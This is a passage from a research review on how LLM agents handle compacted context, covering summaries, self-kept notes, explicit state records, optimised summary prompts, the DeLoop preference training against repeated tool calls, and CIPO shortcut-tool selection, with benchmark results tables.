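The summary covered only the three interactions the harness had most recently removed, and summarising everything it had removed did not improve accuracy. The short summary was probably enough because the agent could track its progress without the older history. The instruction still listed the items, the latest result showed the current form, and the simulated user told the agent to continue until nothing remained. AppWorld offers less of this help, which may be why GPT-5.6 Luna did so much worse there when it kept only recent turns.

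The summary clearly helps, but the benefit of cutting the history alone is less certain because the margins of error for 71.0% and 79.0% overlap. Still, the methods ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the comparison with travel bills and with bills for meals and gifts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less to gain, completing 92.0% of the hotel bills with a shortened history and 94.5% with the summary added.

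### Notes that the agent keeps itself

An agent can also write its own notes while the details are still in its context. Researchers have tried similar ways of organising an agent's memory. MemGPT (2023) divided memory into tiers. Chen and colleagues list HiAgent (2025), which has a hierarchical working memory, among the methods that summarise older interactions.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, gave agents two additional tools. One edits the agent's two-part notes, which record its progress on the plan and the facts it has verified. The other clears the context except for the agent's instructions, the question and the notes. The agent decides when to use each tool.

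The researchers tested the tools on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research, with eight attempts at each question. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Agent | Correct answers | Model calls per question | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web tools only | 19.4% | 45.3 | 1,078,000 |
| With notes, no training | 20.4% | 21.8 | 314,000 |
| With notes, after imitating example runs | 41.6% | 15.9 | 153,000 |
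| With notes, after further reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 15.2 | 136,000 |

The notes can't explain all of the doubled accuracy. The trained agents had learned from 3,173 example runs, most of them by Claude Sonnet 4 on web research, which presumably also taught them to search better. The agent without notes had no such training. The improvement also didn't depend much on clearing the context, because the trained agents did this only about once in five questions. Zhu and colleagues think that an agent with good notes stops searching for things it already knows. That would explain the smaller number of calls, but their figures don't separate repeated calls from others.

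The tools' effect is easier to isolate in the results for Claude Sonnet 4, because the researchers did not train that model. The tools raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 65.0% on GAIA and from 22.7% to 30.7% on 150 questions from BrowseComp, which require long searches. On one BrowseComp question, the agent without notes settled on the wrong person or thing early and could no longer find the mistake among 42 search results. The agent with notes had recorded each identification after verifying it, and recovered.

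Weak models may not benefit. The untrained Qwen3-8B spent much of its effort on its notes, editing them 20.6 times per question. Without training, Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.9 points because it could not reliably format tool calls when it had four tools instead of two.

### Replacing the history with an explicit state

A stricter approach abolishes the history altogether. In *SKILL.state*, by Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026), the agent sees only its instructions $P$, a structured record of the current state $\Sigma_t$ and the latest observation $O_t$. It replies with some reasoning, an action and a list of changes $\Delta\Sigma_t$. The harness checks the changes, discards the reasoning and updates the state:

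$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t \oplus \Delta\Sigma_t,$$

where $\oplus$ means that new values replace old ones and the harness removes entries marked for deletion.

In one test, the agent managed a warehouse with 500 shelves. When a customer orders item 12, for example, the agent looks up the item's location in the state, ships it from shelf 42 and deletes the entry. It does not need to remember when the item arrived.

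Over 200 steps, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action 94% of the time with the explicit state and used about 122,000 tokens. With the full history, it chose correctly 74% of the time and used 2.6 million tokens. The shorter prompt alone does not explain the gain, because the explicit state also beat other methods given about the same amount of space. In that comparison, which Badhe and colleagues ran over 100 steps, the agent scored 94% with the explicit state, 52% with an ordinary summary, and 18% with only its latest turns.

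The method suits the warehouse task unusually well because it is clear from the start that the agent must track which item is on which shelf. A harder test used 100 hacking exercises, with a state that recorded the ideas the agent had tested, the files it was using and a summary of its commands. The agent solved 43.2% of the exercises with the full history and 54.2% with the explicit state, which also used about 60% fewer tokens. The researchers attribute these gains to fewer repeats of failed commands, but they don't report how many repeats there were.

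The method fails if the agent doesn't recognise that a detail will matter and so never writes it into the state. It also works poorly for tasks such as audits, where the history itself is the subject. A model can also lose information by overwriting or deleting entries that it should have kept. Such edits caused 68% of the errors made by the open model Gemma-4-31B, which scored only 42% in the 100-step warehouse.

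### Improving the summary prompt

Developers who want to keep ordinary summaries can change the instructions for writing them. TRACE, a method from Min and colleagues, finds better instructions by testing what the agent does after reading a summary.

TRACE scores each summary with the paired continuations described earlier. If $G$ is the number of blocked or repeated actions in a continuation, the score of a summary $s$ at a compaction boundary $b$ is

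$$Q_b(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[G \mid \text{old context}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G \mid s\big].$$

A score of zero means the summary adds no such actions, and a score of −1 means it adds one on average. Subtracting the agent's behaviour with the old context matters because the agent sometimes makes these mistakes anyway.

The researchers chose 12 boundaries and had the model write three summaries at each. They kept the best and worst summary from each boundary and gave the 12 pairs to a model that proposed five new versions of the prompt. This model was told which summary was better but was not shown what the agent had done afterwards, so that it could not just write rules for individual mistakes. The researchers then ran all five prompts on development tasks and kept the prompt that most often led the agent to solve a task twice in a row.

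In early trials, the proposing model added a rule that variables from earlier code would not remain available, although the agent's instructions stated that they would. The researchers then added those instructions to the proposing model's input.

Their follow-up method, PAIR, searches for harmful compactions instead of comparing summaries. At each point where the context was compacted, Min and colleagues let the agent finish the task once with the summary and once without it. They run a second pair for the half of these points where the summary did the most harm, measured by lost success or additional steps, and a third pair for the worst half of those. A model then reads the contexts and continuations for the points that still look harmful, identifies what went wrong and revises the guidance in the relevant sections of the prompt. With at most three pairs of runs, some points will look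 harmful by chance, but the final choice among five prompts again depends on complete task attempts.

| Method, agent and benchmark | Success, original prompt | Success, revised prompt | Success, no compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 71.4% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| TRACE, Kimi K2.7 Code, AppWorld | 46.1% | 84.5% | 82.7% |
| PAIR, GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 78.6% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
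| PAIR, GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 76.5% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| PAIR, GPT-5.6 Luna, customer service | 74.2% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Kimi's 38-point gain is surprising because the researchers developed the revised prompt with MiniMax and did not adapt it for Kimi. But Kimi had done worse with the original summaries than with simple truncation, so something in the original prompt may have suited it especially badly. A gain this large is unlikely elsewhere.

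PAIR improved reliability more than efficiency. On AppWorld, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 68.5% to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.6% without compaction. The average number of steps hardly changed, from 17.0 to 16.6, compared with 12.1 without compaction. The agent apparently still had to recover lost details but succeeded more often. Including the tokens used to write the summaries, the agent used about as many tokens in total as it did without compaction.

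With TRACE, whose score directly penalises repeated calls, agents took about as many steps as they did without compaction. This fits the method's aim, but the final tests measured steps and success, not repeated calls.

### Records that the agent does not use

Listing agents' earlier calls did not reliably reduce looping in tests by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that agents don't loop only because summaries leave those calls out. On CodeGym with Qwen3-8B, the loop rate was 57.3% with ordinary summaries, 52.0% with a trace of every executed call, and 62.7% with a ledger of the actions the agent had tried. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in episodes that included a compaction, the loop rate was 47.1% with ordinary summaries and 64.4% with a structured trace.

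This seems to conflict with the deletion experiments, in which a single line about a call prevented most immediate repeats, but small risks add up over the many choices an agent makes in an episode. If each step had a 5% chance of being a looping action, 54% of 15-step episodes would contain at least one. A list of past calls may also give the agent text to copy, as Gumaan's experiments with small models suggest. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this happened with the ledger.

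The harness can instead enforce the record with a duplicate blocker, which refuses repeated calls. With the blocker, a looping action ran in only 5.7% of episodes. But the agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The average number of steps fell only from 15.00 to 14.71, and the blocker saved no tokens. A blocker this strict also prevents reasonable retries.

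Other interventions during the episode did no better. The loop rate was 58.7% when the harness detected that the agent was stuck and reminded it, and 55.3% when the harness had the agent criticise its own work first. A penalty on repeated tokens raised the rate to 65.7%, perhaps because looping agents repeat actions rather than words.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' method, DeLoop, changes the model by using the agent's loops as examples of what to avoid and its later recoveries as examples of what to do instead.

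Suppose the agent makes a looping action at step $t$. The researchers save the visible context $x$ just before that step and form a pair:

$$y^- = a_t, \qquad y^+ = a_{t'}, \qquad t' = \min\{u > t : s_u = 0,\ \kappa(a_u) \neq \kappa(a_t)\}.$$

The rejected action $y^-$ is the looping action. The preferred action $y^+$ is the first later action that is not a looping action ($s_u = 0$) and is a different call from $y^-$. Without the second condition, the same call could be both the rejected and the preferred action in a pair if it later returned something new. If the agent never gets out of the loop, the researchers discard the example.

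In the server-counting episode, the rejected action is the repeated search for an unvisited server, and the preferred action is the later call that marks the server as visited. The method needs no correct answers or human judgements. The researchers used 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, and 82.6% of them came from episodes in which the agent failed the task.

They trained the model by direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from such pairs. For each pair, it minimises the loss

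$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes the action $y$ in the context $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability for a frozen copy of the original model.
- The first logarithm is positive if training has made the preferred action more likely than it was originally.
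- The second is negative if training has made the looping action less likely. Because of the minus sign, this also increases the value in the brackets.
- $\beta$, here 0.05, sets how much these changes count.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero as that number approaches 1.

At the start, the two models are identical, so the value in the brackets is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. By the end, the average log-probability had fallen from −40.6 to −132.6 for the looping actions and from −44.0 to −51.1 for the preferred actions. With these averages, the value in the brackets is 0.05 × (92.0 − 7.1), or about 4.25, which gives a loss of 0.01.

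The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected actions, so it can almost vanish even when the preferred action has become less likely. Training on the preferred actions alone left a loop rate of 37.7%, compared with 6.1% for training on the full pairs.

The choice of preferred action still matters. When the researchers kept the rejected actions but replaced each preferred action with one from another pair, the loop rate was 36.1%.

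### Whether the trained agent simply stops sooner

The trained agent took 4.67 steps per task instead of 15.00, and its success rate hardly changed. Part of the fall in the loop rate could therefore be a side effect of answering earlier.

Chen and colleagues give a simple argument for why this needs checking. Suppose an agent can't tell new actions from repeats, so that each action it takes after a compaction has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a looping action. If it makes at most $\varepsilon$ looping actions per task on average, the average number of actions $W$ that it takes after compaction must satisfy

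$$\mathbb{E}[W] \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

For example, with $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can take only half an action on average. It can reduce its looping only by taking fewer actions, whereas an agent that learns to recognise repeats lowers $\delta$ and can keep working.

DeLoop seems to have made the agent both less likely to loop and more likely to submit a final answer. At 250 points where an untrained agent had looped, the researchers compared which action the model chose before and after training. The looping action fell from 15.6% to 6.0% of choices, while submitting a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The agent did not choose the recorded recovery more often (20.8% before and 19.2% after). Some of the training pairs directly encourage submitting an answer, because their preferred action is the agent's final answer.

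Stopping sooner could explain most of the fall in the loop rate. Looping actions made up 4.1% of the untrained agent's first five steps, or at most about 0.2 per episode. If the harness had ended every episode after five steps, at most 21% of episodes could have contained a loop.

But the trained agent also looped less at the same point in an episode. Looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of steps 5 to 9, and from 32.8% to 7.0% of steps 10 to 14. Among episodes with 6 to 10 steps, the share with a loop fell from 33.2% to 13.1%. The two agents reached this length on different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but task selection alone can't easily explain such large differences.

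Training also suppressed some useful repeats, which fell from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps. Looping actions fell more sharply, from 24.9% to 2.5%, so the agent became more selective, and 69.8% of its remaining repeats returned something new. But in tests at points where a retry was reasonable, the trained agent retried in 36.1% of samples, compared with 51.7% for the untrained agent.

A low loop rate is a poor target by itself. With a higher learning rate, the agent looped in only 0.7% of tasks, but it took 1.6 steps on average and its success rate fell to 19.3%. At the chosen settings, answering sooner did no measurable harm, since the agent was just as accurate on the tasks it now answered quickly. Still, the training did not recover the success lost to compaction.

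### Larger models and other tasks

The larger Qwen models shortened their episodes less and gained more.

| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Steps, before and after | Success, before and after | Success with full history, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3%, 6.1% | 15.00, 4.67 | 25.1%, 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9%, 12.3% | 15.28, 8.18 | 45.1%, 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5%, 12.9% | 13.54, 8.82 | 37.7%, 44.8% | 46.7% |

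For the two larger models, training recovered most of the success lost to compaction. Two other results suggest that the drop in looping explains only part of this recovery, and that what the models learn from the preferred actions also matters. Training Qwen3-14B on pairs from the 8B model cut its loop rate even further, to 9.3%, but its success stayed at 44.3%. Training Qwen3-8B only on pairs from environments other than CodeGym raised its success to 31.3%, although it still looped in 55.3% of tasks.

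To make the model useful on more kinds of tasks, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on the CodeGym pairs and 4,635 pairs from household and computer-terminal tasks. This version, DeLoop-Mix, looped in 10.1% of CodeGym tasks and solved 30.3%. The table gives its results in other environments. Open-AgentRL runs the ALFWorld household tasks in a different harness, and each environment has its own rule for detecting repeats.

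| Environment | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2% | 27.6% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% | 73.5% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% | 40.9% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% | 83.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

Success fell slightly on AppWorld and ScienceWorld, neither of which was part of the training. The model could solve so few of these tasks that the drops may be due to chance, but there is no sign that avoiding loops helped. On 830 web research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% while accuracy stayed about the same.

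Training complements the other remedies and can teach the agent to use a record of its past actions. The ledger of those actions had been useless by itself, but combining it with DeLoop-Mix lowered the loop rate from 62.7% to 11.3% and raised success from 23.3% to 29.0%. With the original DeLoop agent and the duplicate blocker together, repeated calls ran in only 1.3% of tasks.

### Training the choice of tool size

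None of this teaches an agent when to take one small step and when to call a shortcut tool. In *CIPO*, Li and colleagues first limit which shortcuts the agent can choose from. They take the tool sequences from successful runs, remove the arguments and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring tools. They keep the collection small by setting a minimum frequency and limiting the number of merges and the length of a sequence. Otherwise, the agent might have one shortcut for searching and reading, another for searching, reading and extracting an answer, and several more that overlap with both.

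They then train the model's choice of tool size with the paired test described earlier, which compares both sizes from the same state. The model makes four attempts at each training task. The first two are ordinary episodes, and the last two repeat them but switch to the other tool size at the first decision where the agent had a choice. If an episode has no such decision, they use the spare attempt for another ordinary episode. They add the difference between the paired results to the task reward, but limit it so that one extreme result can't dominate.

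Li and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They report that it improved task success and decision efficiency over the baselines across several benchmarks. The models improved by choosing better when to use shortcuts, not simply by using them more often.

The comparison is weaker when part of the work is already done, because the method always replaces a shortcut with its first atomic tool. Suppose the agent already knows a file's path but calls a shortcut that searches for the file, reads it and extracts a date. The method would try the search, even though the agent only needs to read the file. It compares the shortcut with `read_file` only if the agent chose `read_file` in the original episode.

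The method also tests only the first suitable decision in each episode, which will often come before the agent has much to forget. Its agents see their full history when they choose, so the results don't show how they would choose after a compaction.

None of these studies tested a remedy on forgetting and shortcut choice together. Researchers could do so by extending the experiment proposed earlier, in which an agent chooses between the two sizes of tool after losing the record of its progress. They would give the agent either an ordinary summary or an improved one and compare how often it called the shortcut in each case.
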